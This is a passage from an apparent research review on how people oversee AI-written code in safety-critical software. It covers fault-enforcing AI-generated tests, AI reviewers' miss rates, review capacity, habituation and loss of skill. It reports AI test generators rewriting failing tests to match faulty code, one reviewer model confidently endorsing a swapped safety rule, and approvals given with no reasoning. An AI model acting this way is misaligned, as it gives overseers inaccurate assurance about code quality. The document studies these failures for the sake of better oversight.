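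People who test their own code can make the same mistake. But according to Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, a developer whose new test fails asks whether the code or the test is wrong, while an AI test generator normally assumes that the code is right and rewrites or discards the test. Models also tend to infer the expected result from the code itself. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a model became worse at recognising correct expected results when the code had a bug. In one case it rejected a correct value, and its stated reason was that the method should return −2, which was what the code returned.

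To measure how often generated tests enforce faults, Charoosaei and colleagues took 145 past pull requests from three scientific and data-analysis Python projects, inserted faults that the projects' own tests had missed, and had a model write tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the new tests were "fault-enforcing", meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and a normal test-generation tool would have discarded those because it keeps only tests that pass.

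After several later changes to the project, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. An engineer who corrects such a fault will see a test fail and may conclude that the correction is wrong. This could happen with the shuttle if its tests feed in speeds directly. Once an engineer added the missing unit conversion, a reading of 29 would apply the brakes and the old test would fail.

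These rates come from an unfavourable case, because the model saw the faulty code and the change but no requirement. Safety-critical projects have written requirements, and two studies suggest that these help. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote expected results for ten real bugs from a written requirement, without seeing the code. The results agreed more closely with the requirement than with the code. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports that a short list of rules led models to write tests that caught more faults and rejected correct code less often. Such a list would probably have exposed the shuttle's boundary fault, but it would have exposed the unit fault only if somebody had written down the sensor's unit.

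A second agent might catch what the first one misread. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services and found that an AI tester that had not seen the first agent's work caught more of them than the first agent's own tests did. Using a model from another company did not increase detection. However, the programs were correct before the faults were planted, so the experiment shows that an agent's own tests are incomplete but not how often a second agent repeats a misreading.

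Zietsman's small experiments show that AI reviewers can miss a safety-critical error. One program calculated the reserve fuel an aircraft must carry. The international rule requires enough for 30 minutes in jets and 45 in piston-engined aircraft. Zietsman swapped the two numbers and asked four AI tools to review the code without giving them the rule. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon Q each missed the swap in all five attempts, while Google's Gemini caught it every time. Claude stated each time that the swapped numbers were the correct rule. If the same model had written the program and its tests, the two would probably have matched, and piston-engined aircraft would have flown with 15 minutes too little reserve fuel.

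Zietsman also planted a violation of a medical coding rule, and all four tools missed it every time. Four tools and five planted faults per experiment are too few to estimate a miss rate. Still, a reviewer should not treat agreement between two AI systems as two separate checks.

### Relying on the tests and the description

Survey answers collected by Rahman and colleagues suggest that reviewers rely on tests more when an AI wrote the code. That is sensible if someone else wrote the tests, but if the agent wrote them, reviewers are putting the extra effort into evidence that can contain the agent's own misreading.

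Reading the tests before the code may help reviewers a little. In *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019), reviewers who read the changed tests first found as many defects in the code as other reviewers did and more defects in the tests, but noticed fewer maintainability problems. The extra test defects they catch could include tests that enforce a fault, though reviewers still have to know the correct behaviour to recognise one.

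There is less evidence about descriptions, and the clearest cases involve AI reviewers. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave several models a change to review in Selenium, a tool for testing websites. A code comment and the pull request description both stated the intended behaviour. The code did not implement it, but every model endorsed the faulty condition. In another case, a model treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. A confident description may mislead human reviewers just as easily, but Yang and colleagues did not test that.

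### AI review comments as a cue

Many reviewers now see a list of AI comments before they read the code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects them. They recruited 29 developers with an average of 11.4 years of programming experience and analysed 72 of their reviews. The programs had between 75 and 528 lines and contained 48 planted issues in total, from duplicated code to wrong logic. For a third of the reviews, the developers started with no comments. For another third they started with a review by GPT-4, and for the rest they started with a list of every planted issue, which the researchers presented as AI-generated.

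Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported 11.8 issues on average, compared with 7.7 for those who worked alone. The additional issues were mostly minor. Two developers outside the experiment rated severity from 1 to 3, and the planted issues averaged 2.2, while GPT-4's other findings averaged 1.6. Both groups found a median of 50% of the planted issues. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers who started from them added very little. One issue GPT-4 missed was a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

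Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review drew developers' attention to the places it flagged. They report that developers kept 89% of the issues it raised, although their averages, 7.1 kept out of 8.8, give 81%. Developers commented on 371 different lines across all the reviews that began from GPT-4's comments, compared with 484 when they worked alone.

This evidence is suggestive but has two weaknesses. Developers who keep the same ready-made comments will comment on the same lines, wherever else they looked. And if GPT-4 found the same easy issues that people find by themselves, both groups could reach 50% without any loss of attention. If GPT-4's findings had instead been unrelated to what people notice, developers who kept all of them and then searched as well as the other group should have reached about 71%, which is GPT-4's 42% plus half of the remaining 58%. Distraction could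 therefore plausibly explain a loss of at most about 21 percentage points, and the true effect is probably smaller.

The developers did not just accept the comments without checking them. Reviews took an average of 56 minutes with GPT-4's comments, 57 with the complete list and 42 without any comments, though the differences were not statistically significant. Confidence also hardly differed. The researchers planted no false comments, so the experiment measures omission errors better than commission errors. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a better model would leave fewer faults for people to miss.

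An earlier experiment suggests that a comment can also help. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked 85 developers to review one of two code changes, each with three bugs, two of them of the same type. Some developers saw a comment, apparently from a previous reviewer, pointing out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers expected these developers to find the other similar bug more often and to overlook the unrelated one.

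In one change, the comment was about a missing check for an empty ("null") value passed into a function, which reviewers rarely look for. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 (62%) found the second missing check, compared with 2 of the 17 (12%) who did not see it. In the other change, the comment was about a bug that reviewers usually look for, and it made no detectable difference. Spadini and colleagues therefore describe existing comments as "positive reminders".

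The study found no significant increase in missed bugs of other types, but its sample was too small to rule one out. In the change with the missing checks, 14 of the 21 developers who saw the comment (67%) found the unrelated bug, compared with 14 of the 17 who did not see it (82%). A difference of this size would matter if it were real.

The two experiments are compatible. One comment about an unusual type of fault prompts the reviewer to look for that fault throughout the change, while a list of nine mostly minor comments directs the reviewer to nine places and makes the review feel finished once those are checked. An AI comment on one missing range check in an infusion pump's code could therefore lead a reviewer to find another, provided it isn't buried among remarks about naming.

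AI material also takes up reviewers' time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024 in which an AI system turned reviewers' comments into proposed code. Reviewers felt responsible for checking this code as well as the author's. Total review time rose by 3.0%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). The team then hid the proposals from reviewers unless they chose to open them.

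Tufano and colleagues recommend showing AI comments only after the reviewer has inspected the code, but developers may not want to wait. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial of two kinds of AI review at the Swedish company WirelessCar. One appeared at the start, and developers could consult the other on demand. They mostly preferred the first, depending on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

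Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggested by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of the code suggested by people. Between 85% and 87% of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after its first comment. Following wrong AI comments is therefore probably a smaller danger than assuming that code the AI did not comment on is sound.

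### What AI reviewers miss

The danger of that assumption depends on how many faults the AI reviewer finds, and published rates differ widely. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in one of its five most important comments in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older, did so in 47.7%.

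*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates. In 174 changes to Python projects, the best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, caught about a third of the known defects, and about 46% and 49% of the severe ones. The commercial tool Gemini Code Assist caught only 8.1% of the known defects, but AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A reviewer could reasonably come to trust such a tool because of its useful comments, despite the many defects it misses.

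| Source | AI reviewer | Material | Known faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 1,000 open-source changes | 71.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | The same changes | 47.7% |
| Pereira and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | 174 Python changes | About 33% |
| Pereira and colleagues | Gemini Code Assist | The same changes | 8.1% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 55 wrong repairs that had passed their tests | 55% |

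Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models and bugs tested. Pereira and colleagues used older models and only defects that the original reviewers had missed. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and these were also easier for the AI. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of them, compared with 64.2% of the bugs that people discovered only after the merge.

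The wrong repairs in Shen and colleagues' study most closely match the faults that concern Spinellis, because they had already passed a set of tests. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of them at its high effort setting and 67% at its low one. At low effort, 18 of its 90 reviews involved no reasoning before the verdict, and all 18 were approvals. A person who sees only the verdict cannot tell these 18 approvals from the others. The acceptance rates may exaggerate the problem, because for 32 of the 55 repairs, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the repair got wrong.

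Shen and colleagues also calculated that if 16.7% of incoming repairs are wrong, approval by Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort raises the probability that a repair is correct from 83.3% to 91.2%. Roughly one approved repair in eleven would still be wrong.

AI reviewers are weakest on the bugs that safety-critical projects most need help finding. In the study by Yang and colleagues, they were much better at finding bugs that were visible in the changed lines than bugs that required knowledge of the rest of the project, and larger changes made detection harder. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two very large private projects at one company, where only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. A brake controller's code depends on sensors, timing and hardware that the changed lines do not show, so the lower performance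 on the private projects is the better guide to how AI reviewers would do on it. Giving the AI reviewer the requirements and interface documents should narrow the gap.

The location of an AI reviewer's comments can also mislead. Across six leading models, the reviewer opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In about a quarter of the runs, a person would have seen comments on the faulty file that missed the bug. Someone who dealt with those comments could easily believe that the file had been checked.

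Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their benchmark. The human part of that figure comes from historical reviews, most of which people did without AI comments. The estimate therefore holds only if people still search as they did before. If they look mainly where the AI has commented, the combined rate falls towards the AI's own 71.9%, because they stop finding the bugs that the AI missed.

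## Review volume, fatigue and loss of skill

Reviewers need enough time to check an agent's changes as thoroughly as they once checked a colleague's. If they must approve more code than they can read, they will miss faults even if they distrust the author, including faults they would recognise on a careful reading. Lack of time therefore causes harm separately from undue trust and deceptive code. It is also easier to estimate, because anyone can count lines of code and working hours.

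### How fast people can read code

The best-known limits on code review speed come from Smart Bear Software, which sells review software. In May 2006 it finished a ten-month study at Cisco Systems, where 50 developers on three continents used its Code Collaborator tool to review every change to a teleconferencing product. The data covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, the company's account on AgileConnection, recommends reviewing about 200 lines at once, and never more than 400, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

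These limits rest on defect density, the number of defects that reviewers found per thousand lines. Smart Bear considered its tool's defect records unreliable, so it sampled 300 reviews at random and counted any code change that would not have happened without the review as a defect. Reviewers found no defects in 61% of those reviews, according to Conley's sceptical reading of the full study, *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*. When reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, defect density was below average in 87% of cases.

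Nobody knew how many faults the code contained, so a low density of reported faults could mean that reviewers missed faults or that there were few to find. Code without faults is also quicker to review, because the reviewer has nothing to write down or discuss. Fast reviews would therefore have low densities even if speed didn't cause reviewers to miss anything. The study had no control group. The average review covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the advised maximum, though a few very large changes may have raised the average.

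In the study, reviewers found defects at a fairly steady rate, around 15 an hour and under 20 in 94% of reviews, whatever the size of the change. If that holds generally, a team that doubles its code without adding review hours will find about as many defects as before, although the code probably contains twice as many.

Formal inspection is far slower. *Inspection rate*, a University of Washington course slide, gives 90 to 125 statements an hour for the meeting alone and 40 person-hours overall for 500 statements, which is close to Fagan's estimate. The total is high partly because of the size of the team. NASA's standard for formal inspections (2013) requires at least three inspectors, including the author and a moderator. In NASA's handbook page *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists*, the moderator calculates the time needed from the amount of material, and meetings last two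 hours at most. Under that rule, more code means more inspection hours. Ordinary pull request review has no such rule, so the hours can stay the same while the code doubles.

### Attention during a session

Vigilance decrement is the drop in detection when people watch for rare signals over a long period. The classic examples are monitoring jobs, such as watching a radar screen, where the observer doesn't control when signals appear. A code reviewer can slow down, go back or take a break, so the effect may be weaker in code review.

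Smart Bear recommends stopping a review after 60 to 90 minutes, but its reasoning is poor. AgileConnection argues that nobody should review for more than an hour because nobody should review more than 400 lines at once, or faster than 400 lines an hour. Those two limits actually imply that a 400-line change takes at least an hour. The article also appeals to common knowledge that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes. According to Conley, the full study noted a sharp fall in effectiveness after about an hour. That is more direct evidence, but the longest reviews were presumably of the largest changes, so the effect of tiredness is hard to separate from that of size.

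Other evidence is mixed. In one experiment, reviewers were more likely to find whichever of two defects came first, which is consistent with fading attention. But the radiologists who read 100 mammograms in about three hours missed fewer cancers than they had in ordinary work, so a long session does not necessarily worsen expert performance when half of the cases are positive. Faults in a good agent's code are much rarer. Limiting sessions to an hour is a reasonable precaution, but the limit is not a measured threshold.

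### A capacity calculation

Reading rates make it possible to check whether a team could review its own output:

hours needed per week = (lines changed per week × readers per change) / lines read per hour

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives good figures for lines changed at one company before and after it adopted AI tools. The average developer there changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. For a team of ten, that is a rise from about 12,100 lines a week to about 28,900. The table gives the hours needed if one person reads each change, or if a full team inspects it.

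| Reading rate | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 lines an hour, Smart Bear's upper limit | 24 hours | 58 hours |
| 300 lines an hour, below which it reports the best detection | 40 hours | 96 hours |
| Formal inspection, 80 person-hours per thousand lines | 970 hours | 2,310 hours |

The ten-person team works 400 hours a week, mostly on things other than review. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, a newsletter from the software company DX, cites earlier research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review, which is 28 hours a week for this team. To read all its code in that time, the team would have had to read about 430 lines an hour in early 2025, just within Smart Bear's limit. In April 2026 it would have had to read about 1,030 lines an hour, a speed at which Smart Bear doubts that anyone is reading the code. At 400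 lines an hour, the team would have covered 39% of the April code.

The inputs are rough. The 7% is a preference, and people may review for longer than they would like. The inspection figures are probably too high, because changed lines include tests and deletions, which people can often read quickly, and a changed line is not always a full statement. The growth is more reliable than the totals, because the hours needed rise by a factor of 2.4 at any fixed reading rate.

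Even before AI, this company could not formally inspect all its code. Ten full-time inspectors could cover about 5,000 lines a week. Safety-critical teams can keep up with inspection largely because they produce much less code per person, and a coding agent removes that limit on output without adding inspectors.

### A company that doubled its output

The company He and colleagues studied sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company placed no limit on spending for AI tools. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.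 The researchers attribute a roughly 1.5-fold rise to the tools, though they are more confident that the tools caused an increase than they are about its size.

Total review volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. A substantive review is one in which a person wrote a comment, and a silent approval is an approval without one.

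| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Substantive human review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer seems to have kept doing about the same amount of careful work while the number of changes roughly tripled, so the lower percentage of substantive reviews probably doesn't mean that reviewers stopped trying. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period there were 310 in the later one. On that scale, substantive reviews rose from about 39 to 65, roughly in step with the number of reviewers. Silent approvals rose from about 50 to around 150, and changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but silently approved roughly twice as many in the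 later period as in the earlier one.

He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that the AI-authored ones were as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. If reviewers had trusted AI too much, they would have given its changes less attention. The company decided which changes were labelled AI-authored, so these findings are only correlations, but they agree with the labelling experiments, in which reviewers did not go easier on AI code.

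The company's overall times from first commit to merge recovered because more changes bypassed human review, not because the company reviewed faster. Among changes with a substantive review, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the volume rose and more than 114 hours at the peak. In 2026 the figure was still around 73 hours.

### Stable revert rates

Reverts undo earlier changes, usually because those changes caused trouble. Their share of pull requests fell slightly during the study. He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their own AI-authored changes. Within seven days of merging one, an author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. The difference of about half a point was not significant, so these authors were busier in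 general, not specifically with repairs. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality.

That conclusion is fair for this company, but a revert only happens after somebody notices a problem. On a web service, errors show up in the logs within hours and the team can undo a change the same day. An infusion pump's software may fail only when an unusual setting coincides with a low battery, and no one will revert the change until that happens to a patient. Reverts mostly measure obvious faults, which tests and AI reviewers catch best.

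Although a smaller share of pull requests was reverted, the number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, while pull requests rose 1.8 times. The increase in reverts would matter to a manufacturer that must answer for every failure. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, but without the company's bug reports, the researchers could not tell whether those fixes repaired old code or new AI code.

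If quality did hold steady, the AI reviewers may have caught the problems that people would have caught. Or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much, which would be more worrying for anyone who relies on human approval. The data cannot distinguish these explanations because automated review spread during the same months that human review declined.

### Meta and open-source projects

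Meta reports the same pressure on a larger scale. Its engineers call a proposed change a diff. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year the average diff merged by a person grew by 105.9% in significant lines of code, and diffs per developer per month rose by 51%. If both figures describe the same diffs, each developer now merges about 3.1 times as much code. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell (they do not give the figures), and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting.

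In open-source projects, the share of changes that people review has held up better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares merged pull requests from early 2024 with those from the three quarters to June 2026, across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. In the later period, about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, much the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

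Human review comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early 2024 level on pull requests with AI use, and to 46% on the others. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, to 2.83 times its former level. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, that growth alone would have cut comments per line to about 35% of their former level, so a fixed amount of reviewing could explain most of the drop. Wordier code could also explain some of it. Accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter got the least human review. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% later, though the later share was around 40% in projects that were active throughout.

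Older data look much worse. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, studied popular projects at a time when coding agents were new to most of them. Among merged pull requests that a person had written with an AI agent, 79.0% had no review or comment from any person except the author, compared with 19.8% of those written without AI. Of the pull requests that agents opened, only 1.3% closed without a human comment or review. Review was missing mainly from AI-assisted changes submitted under a person's name, where the developer who prompted the agent was the only human check. Gao and colleagues suspect that many of these were easy tasks, but they did not examine this.

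Coverage may since have recovered. In one analysis in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. However, for 40.1% of the agent-written changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had invoked the agent. The equivalent share for human-written changes was 21.5%. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, people review agent code more often than human code, and otherwise less often. A safety-critical project can't count that developer, because its independence rules exclude the person who produced the change.

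Open-source maintainers can also refuse a pull request or let it wait for months. A company with a doubling target cannot easily do either, which may be why coverage fell there. A device manufacturer with a launch date faces pressure more like the company's.

### Fatigue, time pressure and triage

A reviewer who approves a change without comment could be tired, hurried, or sensibly deciding that the change needs no more attention. Fatigue makes reviewers worse at finding faults as a session goes on, so a break should restore their ability. Time pressure affects even rested reviewers, because a long queue leaves only a few minutes for each change, and breaks make the queue longer. Reviewers who are triaging skim harmless changes on purpose to save time for dangerous ones, so their scrutiny should stay high where a fault would do the most damage.

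At He's company, the review load doubled while the number of reviews with comments stayed the same, which fits time pressure or triage better than fatigue. Fatigue could still have played a part, because nobody recorded how long each person read or in what order.

Reviewers may also become less critical of AI-written code out of habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period,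 so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew. They argue that reviewers who had only learned that the agents were good would approve more changes but still inspect them as closely. However, comments show the problems reviewers report, not how closely they read. If the code improved, equally careful reviewers would approve more and comment less, and the researchers did not measure code quality. Approval rose with each person's reviewing experience but hardly at all over calendar time, which is evidence against a general improvement in the agents. But experienced reviewers may also have learned to write better instructions for their agents, which would improve the code. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that the experience effect persists after controlling for the size of each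 change, but it uses the same data, so it is not independent confirmation.

Triage makes sense only if reviewers can tell which changes are dangerous, and many apparently can't. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. 68% of respondents said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, and only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects could spread.

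In the same survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, a finding that suits the sponsor's business. Among the findings that suit it less well, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, but 58% said they understood the code's intent and not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. "Manually reviewed" can therefore mean quite different things. Only 22% said their organisation tracked the defects that reached production.

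Meta triages openly, and its RADAR system can approve and merge low-risk diffs with no human review. A trained model first scores how likely each diff is to cause an incident in production, with stricter limits for diffs from some sources. An AI reviewer must then classify every part of the diff as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. By the time Adams and colleagues wrote, RADAR had merged more than 331,000 diffs, and incidents were a fiftieth as common among its diffs as among the rest. However, RADAR accepts only diffs that the model already expects to be harmless, so its incident rate would be lower even if the automated review added nothing.

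The risk model is useful but incomplete. In the example that Adams and colleagues give, flagging the riskiest 10% of diffs catches 60% of those that cause incidents and misses the other 40%. Meta can learn from such misses because it has many incidents to train on and can undo a bad change quickly. A manufacturer of brake controllers has few incidents, so it would have to judge risk from its hazard analysis instead. A missing range check in a file classed as harmless would then get the least attention.

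### Loss of skill

Besides time, reviewers need to know enough to recognise a fault, and they learned much of what they know by writing code. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make a system harder for people to oversee, partly because their skills fade. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to supervise it and step in when it fails, but people kept the skills they need to step in by doing that routine work. Better automation fails less often, so supervisors get less practice, and the failures that remain are likely to be the difficult ones.

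If the argument holds for code, a developer who stops writing control software will become worse at spotting mistakes in it. Bodkin and colleagues quote a similar observation from the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work that models do. One researcher's impression is weak evidence, but he works at one of the companies where AI writes most of the new code.

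The best experimental evidence concerns people who are still learning. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues describe, developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster. Reviewers read and debug code, so this result matters more for review than a drop in writing speed would. The experiments show that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, but not whether it makes them lose one they already have. An experienced engineer who stops writing code may forget slowly or hardly at all.

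Other evidence is less direct. He and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martin-Lopez and colleagues as evidence that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding and sense of ownership of the code. They also cite a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues in which code written with AI help was no harder for developers to modify later than other code. The two results can both be true, because a reviewer can approve readable code without needing to understand it, and a developer who later has to change it will then do the reading that the reviewer skipped.

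Code review used to provide some of the missing practice. Houck points out that it also teaches junior engineers how experienced ones think, and Meta's RADAR team acknowledges that automated review could weaken this. At He's company, accepted changes by junior engineers in 2026 were about half as likely as before to get a written comment from a colleague.

Loss of skill should change a reviewer's errors differently than a growing reluctance to object does. The reviewer in the earlier example flags 80% of faulty changes and 20% of sound ones, a sensitivity of 1.68. If fading skill lowers the sensitivity to 1 and the decision criterion stays neutral, the reviewer flags 69% of faulty changes and 31% of sound ones. More faults escape, and the additional needless objections take up review time that is already short. A reviewer who has only become more reluctant to object, after getting used to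 sound code, makes fewer needless objections.

In safety-critical work, the decline in skill would probably come late. Most of today's inspectors of avionics or pump software spent years writing such code before AI agents could, so their measured detection rates reflect experience that their successors may not get. The people who will review changes to a product near the end of a twenty-year service life are now starting their careers, and many of them are learning to program with an AI assistant.

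## Measures meant to keep reviewers attentive

Reviewers can miss faults because they trust the AI too much, because the faults are hard to see, or because they lack time, and each cause calls for different measures. Researchers have tested most of these measures on web applications or on tasks with no code. The results are therefore better evidence of which measures are worth trying in safety-critical work than of how much they would help there.

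### Instructions and checklists

The easiest measure is to tell reviewers what to look for. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review a 160-line Java change that let people register for a web service. The change contained two vulnerabilities. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file whenever the database reported an error, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

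The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group received no special instructions, and another was asked to look for security problems. The other two were also asked to look for security problems and were each given a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general questions, and the other's had seven questions chosen to suit this change. The table gives the share of each group that found each vulnerability.

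| Instructions | People | Password in the log | Use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

In a study by Braz and colleagues, a one-sentence instruction to look for security problems made reviewers about three times as likely to find a vulnerability, which is a very large effect for one sentence. Of the 117 people who were asked to look for security problems, 84 (72%) found at least one vulnerability, compared with 8 of the 33 (24%) who were not asked. The paper reports that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find one, but eight is the ratio of the odds.

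Neither checklist worked significantly better than the plain instruction. With about 40 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 10 or 15 percentage points, so the checklists may have helped a little. But the conditions favoured the checklists, because both contained questions that pointed to the two vulnerabilities and the software warned anyone who left a question unanswered. Some participants paid little attention to the list or read it only after reviewing the code. Others lacked the knowledge to answer it, including one who had considered MD5 a good choice. A checklist can remind reviewers to look for outdated methods, but they still need to know which methods are outdated.

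In Skitka's flight simulator, the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference. The security instruction may have worked better because it named a kind of problem, while "Verify" was only a general reminder to be careful. However, a similar warning did little for the reviewers who had missed the range check in the earlier experiment.

The instruction's drawbacks are hard to judge because the experiment measured only whether people found the two vulnerabilities. Reviewers who concentrate on security might overlook a timing fault or object to more code that is sound. Participants also saw the instruction only once, and it would probably lose much of its effect if it appeared above every pull request for a year. A pump manufacturer could vary the instruction by basing it on the hazards relevant to each change, for example by asking what happens when the pressure sensor returns no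 reading.

### Committing to a judgement first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision to make the person think about it. For example, a doctor might have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of cognitive forcing with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, offered advice with an explanation.

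Some people saw the AI's advice immediately, and others had no AI. In one of the three forcing conditions, people answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. In another they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in the third they had to click a button to ask for it. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

| Questions | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
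|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed its choice of ingredient 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without it. Even with forcing, they did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Forcing made no significant difference over all questions, so a company that looked only at average performance would see no benefit.

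The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports a 30-second wait as much as it supports making people commit to an answer first. People found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to like and trust a system less when they did well on the questions it got wrong. Forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct answers, with the right ingredient and the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

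The easiest way to apply this in code review is to hide an AI reviewer's comments until the person has recorded their own findings, as Tufano and colleagues recommend. Forming a judgement first is harder when the AI wrote the code, because the code is what the reviewer has to judge. The nearest equivalent is for reviewers to read the requirement before the code and write down what the change should do. Someone reviewing the shuttle's automatic brakes would write that they must come on at 30 km/h, and would have to look up the sensor's unit to work out the matching reading. That would expose the unit fault, which the agent's tests and description both hid.

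This version is untested, and it adds reading time to every change. A hurried reviewer could open the code first and write the expected behaviour afterwards, which would defeat the purpose.

### The effort of objecting

Reviewers may also accept wrong output because rejecting it is more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports and judged, for each table, whether a greenhouse gas figure supposedly extracted by an AI was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

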